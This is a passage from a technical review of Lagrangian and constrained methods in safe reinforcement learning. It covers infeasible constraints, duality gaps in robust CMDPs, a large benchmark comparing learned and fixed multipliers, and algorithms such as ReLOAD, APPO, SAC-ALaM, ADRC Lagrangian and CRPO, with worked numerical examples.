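Constraints can also conflict. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, describe a car that must brake for pedestrians without exceeding an acceleration limit. At 10 metres per second with 5 metres of free road, the car must decelerate at 10 m/s² to stop in time. If the limit is 6 m/s², no policy satisfies both constraints, although each is reasonable on its own.

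Some guarantees hold even when no strictly feasible policy exists. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) proves such guarantees for constraints drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. Its bounds on regret and cumulative violation grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Normalised multipliers and the bootstrap constraint

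Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by making the weights on reward and costs sum to one. For K constraints, the program learns numbers z_1, …, z_K and computes

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + Σ_j exp(z_j)),

where a₀ belongs to the reward, whose weight λ₀ is whatever remains. In the experiment with the impossible constraint, the multipliers and the critic's loss then stayed bounded. This was a single scenario designed to show the failure, so it does not tell us how often normalisation is necessary.

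Normalisation limits the size of the policy update but not the weight of cost relative to reward. With one constraint, a₀ = 0 and z = 5, cost has 99.3% of the weight and reward 0.7%, a ratio of 148. An agent facing an impossible limit therefore still almost stops learning its task.

Adding constraints has a similar effect. The method keeps every z at or above zero, so with a₀ = 0 and five constraints, reward would have at most a sixth of the weight even when the agent satisfied all five. In the five-constraint experiment, the agent learned to obey the limits but failed entirely at the task, although it had handled each constraint on its own.

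They then made success a constraint as well, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then satisfied all the constraints and solved the task. It learned much faster with what they call a bootstrap constraint, which gives the ordinary reward either its own weight or the success constraint's weight, whichever is larger. While the agent keeps missing its goal, the weight on success grows, which also increases the reward for moving closer to the goal. These results are averages over five seeds. The combined method also worked on a much larger map with four behavioural constraints, after up to 50 million steps.

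The bootstrap constraint helps an agent find a feasible policy when one exists. If no policy can reach the goal in 99% of episodes, the constraint adds another limit that can't be met. On the larger map, Roy and colleagues required the agent to reach the goal in only 80% of episodes.

### Relaxing the limit at a price

Another remedy lets training choose how far to relax the limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this approach, called resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023. With a quadratic price on the relaxation ζ, the problem for a policy becomes

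maximise J_R(π) − αζ²/2 subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + ζ.

At the solution, relaxing the limit slightly further would add as much to the return as to the penalty for relaxing it. For a given multiplier λ, the best relaxation is ζ = λ/α, so λ now rises in proportion to J_C − d − λ/α. If the agent can get no lower than 30 contacts against a limit of 25, and α is 0.2, the multiplier settles at 1 instead of growing forever.

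Adding the friction term μλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, with μ = 1/α, gives this same update. In the two-action problem, that term stopped the oscillation but left the final policy above the limit by μ. In resilient learning, that excess is a deliberate choice with a stated penalty. The 2024 paper applies the idea to forecasting models, so it does not measure how the relaxation affects a reinforcement learning agent.

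When constraints conflict, the user may prefer to rank them. Andrews and colleagues do this for a simulated car that learns from an expert driver's demonstrations rather than from reward. They use an augmented Lagrangian with a constant penalty coefficient for the pedestrian constraint and a shrinking one for the acceleration limit. For convex problems, they prove that the method satisfies the first constraint exactly if possible, then minimises the violation of the second, and only then imitates the expert. The proof does not cover optimising a neural network's weights. In their toy simulation, the expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. The learned driver did so in 14% when both constraints had equal priority, in none when the pedestrian constraint came first, and in 31% with only the acceleration limit.

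### When the worst case opens a duality gap

Strict feasibility does not guarantee a zero duality gap in a robust CMDP, where the policy must do well under the worst transition probabilities in a known range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, gives a counterexample with only two states.

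The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a home state. Its discounted number of visits to a second state must also reach a threshold. Under one action, the agent always stays home. Under the other, it stays home with probability p, which is between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise visits the second state. After each visit, it returns home. The worst case for reward is p = 0.25, because the agent then leaves home most often, while the worst case for the constraint is p = 0.75, because it leaves least often.

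With a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, the best policy tries to leave with probability 8/9 and earns 1.5, while the dual value is 1.509. A policy that always tries to leave reaches 0.222 on the constraint, above the threshold, so the Slater condition holds and the duality gap comes entirely from the uncertainty about p.

The gap also depends on which policies the agent may use. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then either always tries to leave (with probability 0.9) or always stays home (with probability 0.1). It then earns 1.509 and meets the threshold exactly. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves a zero gap for robust problems by working with a different set of policies, as Ma and colleagues note.

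Their own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does without multipliers. In each round, it estimates the worst-case reward and constraint values and does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the update improves that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is too far below the current target, the update improves reward.
- If both are satisfactory, the program saves the policy and resets the target to its reward.

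The program returns the best policy it has saved, which need not be the last iterate. The theorem allows a reward shortfall and a constraint violation that shrink as 1/√T, plus an error, proportional to the width of the uncertainty range, that more training does not remove.

On a grid with a short, risky path and a longer, safer one, RRPO learned the safer path. CRPO, a similar switching method that ignores uncertainty, chose the short one and risked breaking the constraint on slippery ground. Ma and colleagues did not test a primal-dual method, and they point out that such a method may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

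## Learned multipliers against the best fixed ones: 2,480 training runs

On most benchmark tasks, a policy can reach the cost limit, and some fixed multiplier should get it there. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) searched for that multiplier by brute force and compared it with learned ones. They published a much larger revision in March 2026 as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

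### The search for the best fixed multiplier

Spoor and colleagues used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks, in which a Point robot drives in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. The other four are velocity tasks, in which the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward under a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. They used ten random seeds per multiplier and trained every agent for 35 million steps, in 1,750 rounds of 20,000.

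They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of each run and smoothed the results into curves. They estimated λ* as the multiplier at which the cost curve crosses the limit. They then trained ten agents with λ fixed at that value, ten with the standard gradient update and ten with the PID rule, which also responds to the current violation. They did this at two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. The total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs, which took about 57,000 core-hours.

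The search alone used 250 runs per task, and a learned multiplier is meant to make it unnecessary. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a smaller example of the saving. Training a classifier with at least half its weights set to zero took seven full training runs with a bisection search over fixed penalties and one with a constrained method.

### Why the slope of the frontier is a price

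Training with a fixed multiplier gives one point on a plot of return against cost. If training finds the best policy for every multiplier, the points lie on the Pareto frontier, where a higher return requires a higher cost.

The optimal multiplier for a cost limit is the slope of this frontier at the limit. For example, if one more contact per episode would increase return by 0.5 points, training moves towards higher cost at λ = 0.3 and towards lower cost at λ = 0.8.

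Over all stochastic policies the frontier is concave, so its slope never increases as the allowed cost rises. Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and cost limits trace the same frontier, although no simple formula converts one into the other. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that for finite problems with long-run average costs, the frontier between one reward and one cost is a chain of straight edges. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in a single state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses a similar result for discounted problems, where the achievable values are exactly the weighted averages of deterministic policies' values.

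For any fixed multiplier, at least one of the best policies is a corner. To reach a cost limit between two corners, the robot must randomise in the state where their policies differ. Suppose the first policy visits that state in 30% of steps and the second in 10%. By Luo and Pappas's formula, the robot must take the first policy's action there with probability 0.75 to incur the average of their two costs. At λ*, which equals the edge's slope, every policy along the edge scores the same, so λ* does not determine which one to use, as in the two-action problem.

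### The units of λ in this study

The multipliers in the study are not slopes in points of return per contact. In every run, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient by the factor that Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020,

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

so the price in ordinary units is λβ. On the goal task, the fixed-multiplier agents for limits of 10 and 25 differ by 18 points of return and 17 contacts, a slope of about 1.1. Their multipliers were 4.67 and 2.31. On Walker2d the slope between the two fixed-multiplier results is about 4.1, and the multipliers were 1.19 and 0.53.

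With exact gradients, a policy trained with this rescaling would be stationary when ∇J_R = λβ∇J_C. The right-hand side has length λ‖∇J_R‖, so λ must be 1 unless the reward gradient is zero. Every point on the sloping part of the frontier would therefore have the same multiplier, and a fixed λ could not select one of them. Stooke and colleagues wanted the factor to push λ* towards 1 because that would give users an obvious starting value.

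The measured values of λ* range from 0.07 to 7.95. Noise probably explains much of this spread, because a noisy gradient estimate has a substantial norm even where the true gradient is small. Still, on all four velocity tasks λ* was above 1 for the limit of 25 and below 1 for the limit of 400. The sweep did not cover the lowest value, which was for Hopper at 400.

Because β changes during training, the penalty per unit of cost changes even when λ is fixed. The comparison is therefore between two changing penalties, and only the one with the learned multiplier responds to the cost limit.

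### A frontier that is steep, flat and steep again

On the button task, the measured frontier has a fairly constant slope. On Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again, so it is not concave.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so its own trade-off curve may have a dent. But a sweep of fixed multipliers with a perfect optimiser would not show the dent. Let policy 1 be the best one the network can represent at λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a higher λ₂. Since neither can be improved at its own multiplier,

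λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ λ₂(C₁ − C₂),

where R and C are returns and costs. The slope between the two points lies between λ₁ and λ₂, so slopes still fall as cost rises. The sweep would jump over a dent and leave a gap in the curve.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate such a jump with the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The minimiser is π/2 for penalty weights below 1, which violates the limit, and 0 for weights above 1, which is far too cautious. No fixed weight gives the solution, x = arcsin ε. A multiplier with integral and proportional terms reached this solution at every limit they tested, provided the damping was strong enough.

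The shape of the Hopper curve therefore seems to come from the optimiser, which may have stopped at different local optima for different multipliers. Noise could also explain it, because Spoor and colleagues averaged seeds with widely scattered results and then smoothed the curves. They suggest that smoothing caused the slight rises in return with λ in small regions on Hopper and the box-pushing task. PPO also trained on discounted rewards and costs, whereas the limits apply to totals over an episode.

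A preliminary test with SAC also suggests that these curves depend on the algorithm. On the circle task, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, SAC-Lagrangian's frontier showed a worse trade-off than PPO-Lagrangian's. The true frontier depends only on the task, so SAC's curve must lie below it, and PPO's may too.

### Results at two cost limits

The table gives return and cost for three of the eight tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

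| Task and cost limit | λ* | Fixed λ*: return / cost | Gradient update: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| PointButton1, 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
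| Walker2d, 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID earned more than three times the return of the other methods, but incurred nearly three times the permitted cost. With a limit of 25, all three methods earned similar returns and exceeded the limit. A benchmark that used only the limit of 25 would not show the large difference at 10.

Spoor and colleagues count a method as best in a setting if it has the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. The gradient update was best in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, no method kept its average cost within the limit. On the four navigation tasks, the gradient update was best on three when the limit was 10, but PID was best on three when it was 25.

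Some of these wins are within the noise. On the box-pushing task with a cost limit of 25, the gradient update was disqualified because its average cost was 25.35. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.37 and the standard error about 0.75, so the average was less than half a standard error above the limit. PID's lead in return on that task, 5.5 against 4.4, is about one standard error.

Differences in return can also reflect how much of the cost budget a method used. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 25, the gradient update scored 459 points more than the fixed multiplier, but its cost was 22.6, compared with 3.0 for the fixed multiplier. The extra return could come from running faster within the limit rather than from a better trade-off between speed and cost.

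### A PID rule with almost no proportional term

The PID settings probably caused the reversal on the navigation tasks. Both K_P and K_I were 0.0001, and K_D was zero. At these settings, an excess of 17.5 contacts adds 0.00175 to λ through the proportional term, no more than the integral term adds in one round. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.1 to 1, which are 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. With so little damping and no derivative term, this PID version is in effect a gradient update with a very small step size.

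PID's integral term moves slowly in OmniSafe's code. It starts at the initial multiplier, which was 1 in this study, and each round adds K_I times the excess cost. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, λ had to rise from 1 to λ* = 4.67. To get there by the end of the 1,750 rounds, the robot would have to average 31 contacts over the whole run, 21 above the limit. PID's final cost of 27.5 is consistent with a multiplier that was still rising or had only recently reached λ*. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced PID's final cost by only 3.4 contacts.

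With Adam and the gradient update's step size of 0.035, the same as in SafePO, λ can rise this much in about 105 rounds.

How fast PID raises λ also depends on the task, because the same gains are applied to very different costs. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO had a cost of about 48 on PointGoal1, 152 on PointButton1 and 903 on Walker2d. At these costs and a limit of 25, PID would raise λ by about 0.002, 0.013 and 0.088 per round, respectively. This may be why PID met the limit on PointButton1, where λ* was 4.33, but not on PointGoal1, where λ* was only 2.31. On Walker2d, PID can even raise λ faster than a gradient update with Adam.

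Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration, which they describe as the most common in practice. Their results are a reason for caution about the gains in that configuration, but they provide little evidence about how a well-tuned proportional term would perform.

### What changed between the two versions

The October 2025 version covered only the four navigation tasks and one cost limit, 25. It used a separate list of fixed multipliers for each task, for example 0 to 7.5 for PointGoal1. It concluded that learned multipliers could match the best fixed one and sometimes beat it. The gradient update matched it on the circle and goal tasks and beat it on the button and box-pushing tasks. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to training taking very different paths when λ changes.

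The revision does not clearly reproduce the two wins. On the button task, the gradient update again got more reward than the fixed multiplier, but its cost was almost twice as high and slightly over the limit. On the box-pushing task, it got less reward, 4.4 against 5.0.

The training setup had also changed. The hidden layers grew from 64 to 512 units, the batch size from 64 to 1,024 and the initial multiplier from 0.001 to 1. The revised settings also list the gradient rescaling, which the earlier table does not. It is impossible to tell which of these changes altered the result. The higher initial multiplier alone could matter, since the multiplier has less far to rise from 1 than from 0.001.

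### Finding the limit without finding λ*

Many agents trained with λ fixed at λ* did not end near the limit, so λ* alone is not enough for training. At a limit of 25, their average cost was 4.75 on the circle task and between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four velocity tasks. On Ant, the average return at that limit was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697, so training must have gone badly wrong for at least some seeds.

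With the cost limit set at 400, some fixed-multiplier agents finished above the limit and others below it. Their cost varied more across seeds than that of either learned rule on all four tasks. The standard deviation ranged from 199 to 428 for the fixed multiplier, from 35 to 191 for the gradient update, and from 25 to 132 for PID. A learned multiplier can correct each run separately, raising the penalty for a robot that runs too fast and lowering it for one that runs too slowly.

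The gradient update exceeded the limit in four of the 16 settings, by at most 11%, while PID and the fixed multiplier each exceeded it in seven. These results are good evidence that a learned multiplier can bring the average cost close to a chosen limit without a search. They are much weaker evidence that λ converges to λ*, because a run can have the right average cost while its multiplier keeps moving. Stooke and colleagues note that λ may drift away from λ* even if it starts there, since each round only partly optimises the policy.

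The averages also cover the last 1.75 million steps, or about 87 rounds, so they can hide swings around the limit. Spoor and colleagues point out that individual runs may break the limit even when the average over seeds stays within it, and they ask whether users should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

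## Algorithms designed from the theory, tried with neural networks

Several groups have built a device from a convergence proof, such as an optimistic step or a quadratic penalty, into a deep learning algorithm. The proofs mostly cover lookup tables, convex problems or simplified models of training, so experiments are needed to show whether the devices still help with deep networks. A new multiplier rule has a strong baseline to beat, since the ordinary gradient update ended within the cost limit in 12 of 16 settings in Spoor and colleagues' tests.

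### ReLOAD: predicting the next gradient

The circling in the two-action problem is the starting point for Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*. In their method, the policy and the multiplier both replace the current gradient g_k with

2g_k − g_{k−1}.

This is the current gradient plus its latest change, which amounts to a guess that the gradient will change by the same amount again.

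Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy, the other chooses y to maximise it, and both use step size η. As in the two-action problem, ordinary steps spiral away from the optimum, at (0, 0). Because y has just changed by about ηx, the optimistic step for x contains an extra term of about −η²x, which pulls x towards zero. The step for y contains a similar term. With η = 0.1, each ordinary step increases the distance from the optimum by 0.5%, so the distance grows 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Each optimistic step reduces it by 0.5%, leaving less than 1% of the starting distance after 1,000 steps.

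Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not always enough for convergence, so the convenient option of making only the multiplier's update optimistic and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone can fail. In the xy example, the two players keep circling. The proof does not rule out PID control, however. Apart from clipping at zero, an optimistic multiplier update is the PID rule with K_P = K_I and K_D = 0, whereas Stooke and colleagues removed the oscillation on DoggoButton1 with a K_P 100 times as large as K_I. A larger K_P also damps the oscillation in the xy example.

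The paper proves that the last policy and the last multiplier converge to a solution, but the theorem applies to visit frequencies rather than network weights and assumes exact gradients. The paper also proves a fast convergence rate, which requires more curvature than this Lagrangian has.

The deep version applies the formula to the critic's predictions. It keeps a copy of the previous critic to compare old and new predictions for the same states and actions, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that this non-convex version lacks a theory.

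They repeated each experiment with eight seeds. In the first, which was close to the two-action problem, the agent could collect a reward at most half the time. The ordinary loop circled the solution, while ReLOAD settled near it. Averaging the weights of the ordinary agent's networks did not help. ReLOAD also failed to converge when they removed the limit on policy changes.

The ReLOAD paper then tested its algorithm on five simulated robot tasks, selected because ordinary agents oscillate on them. In one, a two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its body low. The ordinary agent's learning curve looked steady when averaged over seeds, but in single runs the agent switched between walking upright and lying on the ground. The agent trained with ReLOAD learned to move on its knees.

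On these tasks, ReLOAD finished with a higher average score (reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit) than ordinary Lagrangian training, a PID agent and an agent with a fixed multiplier. A simpler optimistic method, which reused the gradient from the previous minibatch, had almost matched ReLOAD on the two-state problem but fell much further behind here. In a large task, successive minibatches contain different situations, so the previous gradient is a poor guide to how the current one is changing.

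Moskovitz and colleagues chose tasks that cause oscillation, so their results do not show how often optimism is useful. On an existing benchmark whose constraint thresholds were extreme enough to avoid oscillation, ReLOAD did at least as well as the baselines in nearly every setting and better in the hardest ones.

### APPO: a penalty that acts in the same round

In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added to PPO the kind of quadratic penalty that CAL later used. In their algorithm, APPO, the weight on cost is

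max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)),

where σ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.2, the weight is 1 at the limit, 3 at 10 contacts above it and 0 at 5 contacts below it. The penalty therefore begins before the policy reaches the limit.

After the policy update, the same formula gives the new λ. An ordinary multiplier with learning rate σ would reach the same value, but that value would not affect the policy until the next round. Near the solution, APPO's remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/σ. If λ is 0.5 too low, the violation is 2.5 contacts at σ = 0.2 and 0.5 at σ = 1. APPO raises σ during training whenever a measure of the violation exceeds 1/σ.

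Dai and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one when σ is above some finite value. The theorem assumes that each constrained policy update is solved exactly, but the program takes clipped gradient steps on sampled data.

APPO was compared with seven other methods on eight tasks. Among the methods that kept their average cost within the limit, APPO had the highest return on six tasks and tied for the highest on one. On the eighth, it scored 0.6 points less than the PID Lagrangian, with both scoring almost 5,000. Its lead over the ordinary multiplier was clear on a running task for the Ant robot, at 1,063 to 998, but less certain on a button task for the Point robot, where the scores were 8.6 and 6.6 with 95% confidence intervals of more than 7 points either way.

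Removing λ and keeping only the penalty made the method less adaptable to a new cost limit. With settings tuned at a limit of 50, APPO also met a limit of 25, while the penalty-only methods could need retuning.

On the Point robot's goal task, APPO scored 23.6 and the ordinary multiplier 16.2, and both kept cost within the limit of 25. But in Spoor and colleagues' version of the task, an ordinary multiplier scored 22.8 at a cost of 25.5 after 35 million steps. The two studies used different code, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better settings or longer training could close much of the gap.

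### SAC-ALaM: one multiplier per state

A limit on average cost lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. A state-wise constraint applies the limit to every state separately, so each state needs its own multiplier. Feasible Actor-Critic uses a network λ_w(x) to supply these multipliers and updates its weights w by gradient ascent. The algorithm was sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate in SafeRL-Kit.

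This does not raise each multiplier in proportion to its own state's violation, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. If state x has a violation of v, a small step with learning rate α changes the multiplier at another state y by about

α v ∇λ_w(x)·∇λ_w(y).

For example, let v = 1 and α = 0.1, and suppose the gradient at x has a product of 4 with itself and 3 with the gradient at a nearby safe state. The multiplier should rise by 0.1 at x and stay the same at the safe state, but it rises by 0.4 at x and by 0.3 at the safe state.

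Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, computes a target for each state,

max(0, λ_w(x) + ρF(x)),

and fits the network to the targets by regression. F(x) is the predicted cost from x, minus any permitted amount, and ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty that SAC-ALaM also adds to the policy's objective. Wherever the target is positive, the first regression step goes in the same direction as gradient ascent, because the fitting error is exactly ρF(x). Later steps can undo the spillover. The safe state's target has not moved, so its raised multiplier now counts as an error. SAC-ALaM takes five such steps per update, and the correction works only if the program holds the targets fixed during them.

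The proof shows that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the policies is optimal. It assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that the cost from every state is convex, and that the program solves each policy update exactly. Writing an ordinary CMDP in terms of visit frequencies would make it convex, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this is hard to extend to a constraint on every state.

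The theory also sets the cost limit at zero, so the Slater condition fails. The experiments used a default limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost, equivalent to about one contact per 1,000 steps if contacts are evenly spread.

The team trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 4 million steps, with five seeds. SAC-ALaM had the best average combination of return and cost, while the ordinary SAC-Lagrangian and the gradient-ascent multiplier network oscillated strongly. Replacing the regression step in SAC-ALaM with gradient ascent increased oscillation and worsened returns and costs, which is the most direct evidence for the regression step.

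SAC-ALaM's trained multipliers also made physical sense. Its network raised the multiplier around obstacles when the robot moved faster and would need more room to brake. At high speed, the gradient-ascent network assigned almost the same high risk everywhere.

### Learning rates that depend on the multiplier

The policy's learning rate may also need to change with the multiplier λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO-Lagrangian on a car task with λ fixed at 1 or 5. The better learning rate was 0.0006 at λ = 1 and 0.0003 at λ = 5. At λ = 1, the agent trained with the lower rate did not meet its cost limit.

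A standard argument from optimisation explains the pattern. Let L_R and L_C bound how fast the gradients of return and cost can change as the policy's parameters change. The corresponding bound for the Lagrangian is

L(λ) = L_R + λL_C.

A larger λ allows sharper curvature, so the safe step is smaller. Chen and colleagues derive two alternative learning rates for the policy, 1/(2L) and μ/(2L²), where μ is a lower bound on the curvature. Their analysis keeps the multiplier's learning rate constant. If L_R = L_C, raising λ from 1 to 5 makes the first policy rate three times smaller and the second nine times smaller.

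PPO-Lagrangian already divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. In plain gradient descent, this would have the same effect as using the first rate with L_R = L_C. Adam largely cancels this division, so changing the learning rate explicitly can still matter.

The proof assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the network's parameters. Chen and colleagues concede that this is generally false in reinforcement learning, though it may hold near a local solution. Even with that assumption, if L is 100 times μ, one step at the second rate is guaranteed to reduce the squared distance to the best policy by only 0.0025%.

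The practical algorithm combines the adaptive rates with a PID multiplier. In four simulated environments, with both PPO and DDPG (an algorithm that learns from stored data), it matched or beat constant learning rates and trained more steadily. These tests support adjusting the policy's learning rate but do not compare the method with other ways of stabilising the multiplier.

### ADRC: a moving target for the cost

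Active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, is an engineering method that estimates unknown influences on a system and cancels them. In January 2026, it became a multiplier rule in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They model the cost as

J_C″ = f − λ,

where f stands for everything except the multiplier that affects the cost, including noise and changes in the policy. (The paper writes the last term with a plus sign, but its update rule fits a multiplier that lowers cost.) A filter called an observer estimates f from past costs.

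The rule also replaces the fixed limit with a reference r(t) that starts at the agent's initial cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 75 and is not yet changing, the limit is 25 and the speed setting c_r is 0.1, then

r(t) = 25 + 50(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t).

The reference is 62 at t = 10, 45 at t = 20 and 27 at t = 50. With e for the current cost minus r, the full rule is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + (k_d + ω)e′ + ωk_p∫e dt − r″.

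The three gains k_p, k_d and ω are positive, and ω sets the speed of the observer.

If r is the limit, the last term vanishes and leaves a PID rule, so the observer only provides a particular way of choosing the three PID gains. A moving reference changes the rule itself. In the example, −r″ gives λ a starting value of 0.5, so the agent is penalised for its cost before any violations have accumulated. If the agent's cost instead starts below the limit, the reference starts at the same value, and the rule penalises the agent when its cost rises faster than planned.

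The theory shows that, when ω is large enough, the observer tracks disturbances in this model more accurately than an integral controller. It does not compare ADRC with a well-tuned PID rule. The minimum ω depends on how strongly the cost affects f, which the program estimates from ratios of differences between successive measured costs. When two costs are almost equal, noise can make such a ratio very large, and the program keeps the largest value so far.

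The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, for four base algorithms. TD3, like DDPG, learns from stored data.

| Task and base algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
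| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest figure in every row, but it made little difference on RacecarGoal with the two algorithms that use stored data. In the other six rows, agents trained with ADRC still exceeded the limit for 29% to 47% of training.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ADRC's violation rate depended on its settings, although they present it as a way to avoid tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the rate was 20% at k_p = 0.01, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1. Removing the moving reference raised the rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the adjustment of ω raised it to 54%. Chance may account for part of these differences, because the full method's 33% is well below its 47% average in the main comparison, where the standard deviation was 22 points.

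### Structural Dual Adaptation: solving for the multiplier

For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as possible if the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* smooths this jump. After each batch of episodes with returns R_i and costs C_i, the program finds the λ between 0 and 10 that minimises

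τ log[mean of exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ)] + λ(d − ĉ) + λ²/(2β),

where ĉ is the average cost and τ and β are fixed settings. The quadratic term guarantees a single solution, and 15 steps of a simple search find it. Between the two ends of the range, the solution satisfies

λ = β(ĉ + m − d).

Here m is another average of the costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty.

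If every episode has the same cost, m equals ĉ and the rule becomes λ = β(2ĉ − d). With a limit of 25 and the experiments' default β of 0.1, λ is zero, so there is no penalty, until the cost passes 12.5, half the limit. It reaches 2.5 at the limit and 10 at a cost of 62.5.

This rule keeps no running total of past violations, so it does not correct a lasting error. In the same example, the cost settles at the limit only if the optimal multiplier is 2.5. It settles above the limit if the optimal multiplier is 5, and below the limit if it is 1. The paper proves convergence to the optimum of the entropy-regularised problem for one particular β, which depends on the optimal multiplier that the algorithm is supposed to find.

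For other values of β, the theory bounds the constraint violation and the lost reward. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound on lost reward is 250, which is vacuous unless the entropy bonus is large.

The convergence theorem requires the policy and the multiplier to respond weakly enough to each other. For two actions, τ = 1 and an entropy coefficient of at most 1, the paper's explicit constants guarantee this condition only when β is below 10⁻⁴⁸⁸. These constants are worst-case values, and the rule can evidently work at β = 0.1, but the theorem does not explain why.

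One set of experiments used HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera. The PPO version of the new method was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. It also outscored human players in six settings.

The PID baseline exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than about 5%. Its integral term steers the cost towards the limit, so small errors can leave the cost slightly above or below it. With the new method, the cost usually settled further below the limit, which partly explains why the method met the limit in every setting.

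However, a lower cost would not normally bring more reward. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, the new method earned a reward of 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID and 9.7 for unconstrained PPO. Better control of the multiplier is unlikely to fully explain why the new method earned about twice as much as unconstrained PPO. The baseline results came from archived runs, usually three per setting compared with five for the new method, so differences in training may have contributed.

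The evidence is clearer on the OmniSafe velocity tasks. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian's cost exceeded the limit in 39% of updates and the new method's in 7%, at almost the same reward. The new method's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update, so the cost can become steadier without the multiplier doing so.

A control experiment tested the early penalty without the rest of the rule. The penalty started at half the limit, and the current average cost did not shift that point. On Ant, the control's violation rate was 25%, so an early penalty alone probably explains part of the improvement. On Swimmer, the control exceeded the limit in 74% of updates, compared with 27% for the full method.

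### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published in 2021, has no multiplier. Before each policy update, it estimates the cost and compares it with the limit plus a small tolerance. If the cost is higher, the update only reduces cost. Otherwise, it only increases reward. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 2, the update reduces cost when the estimate is 29 and increases reward when it is 26.

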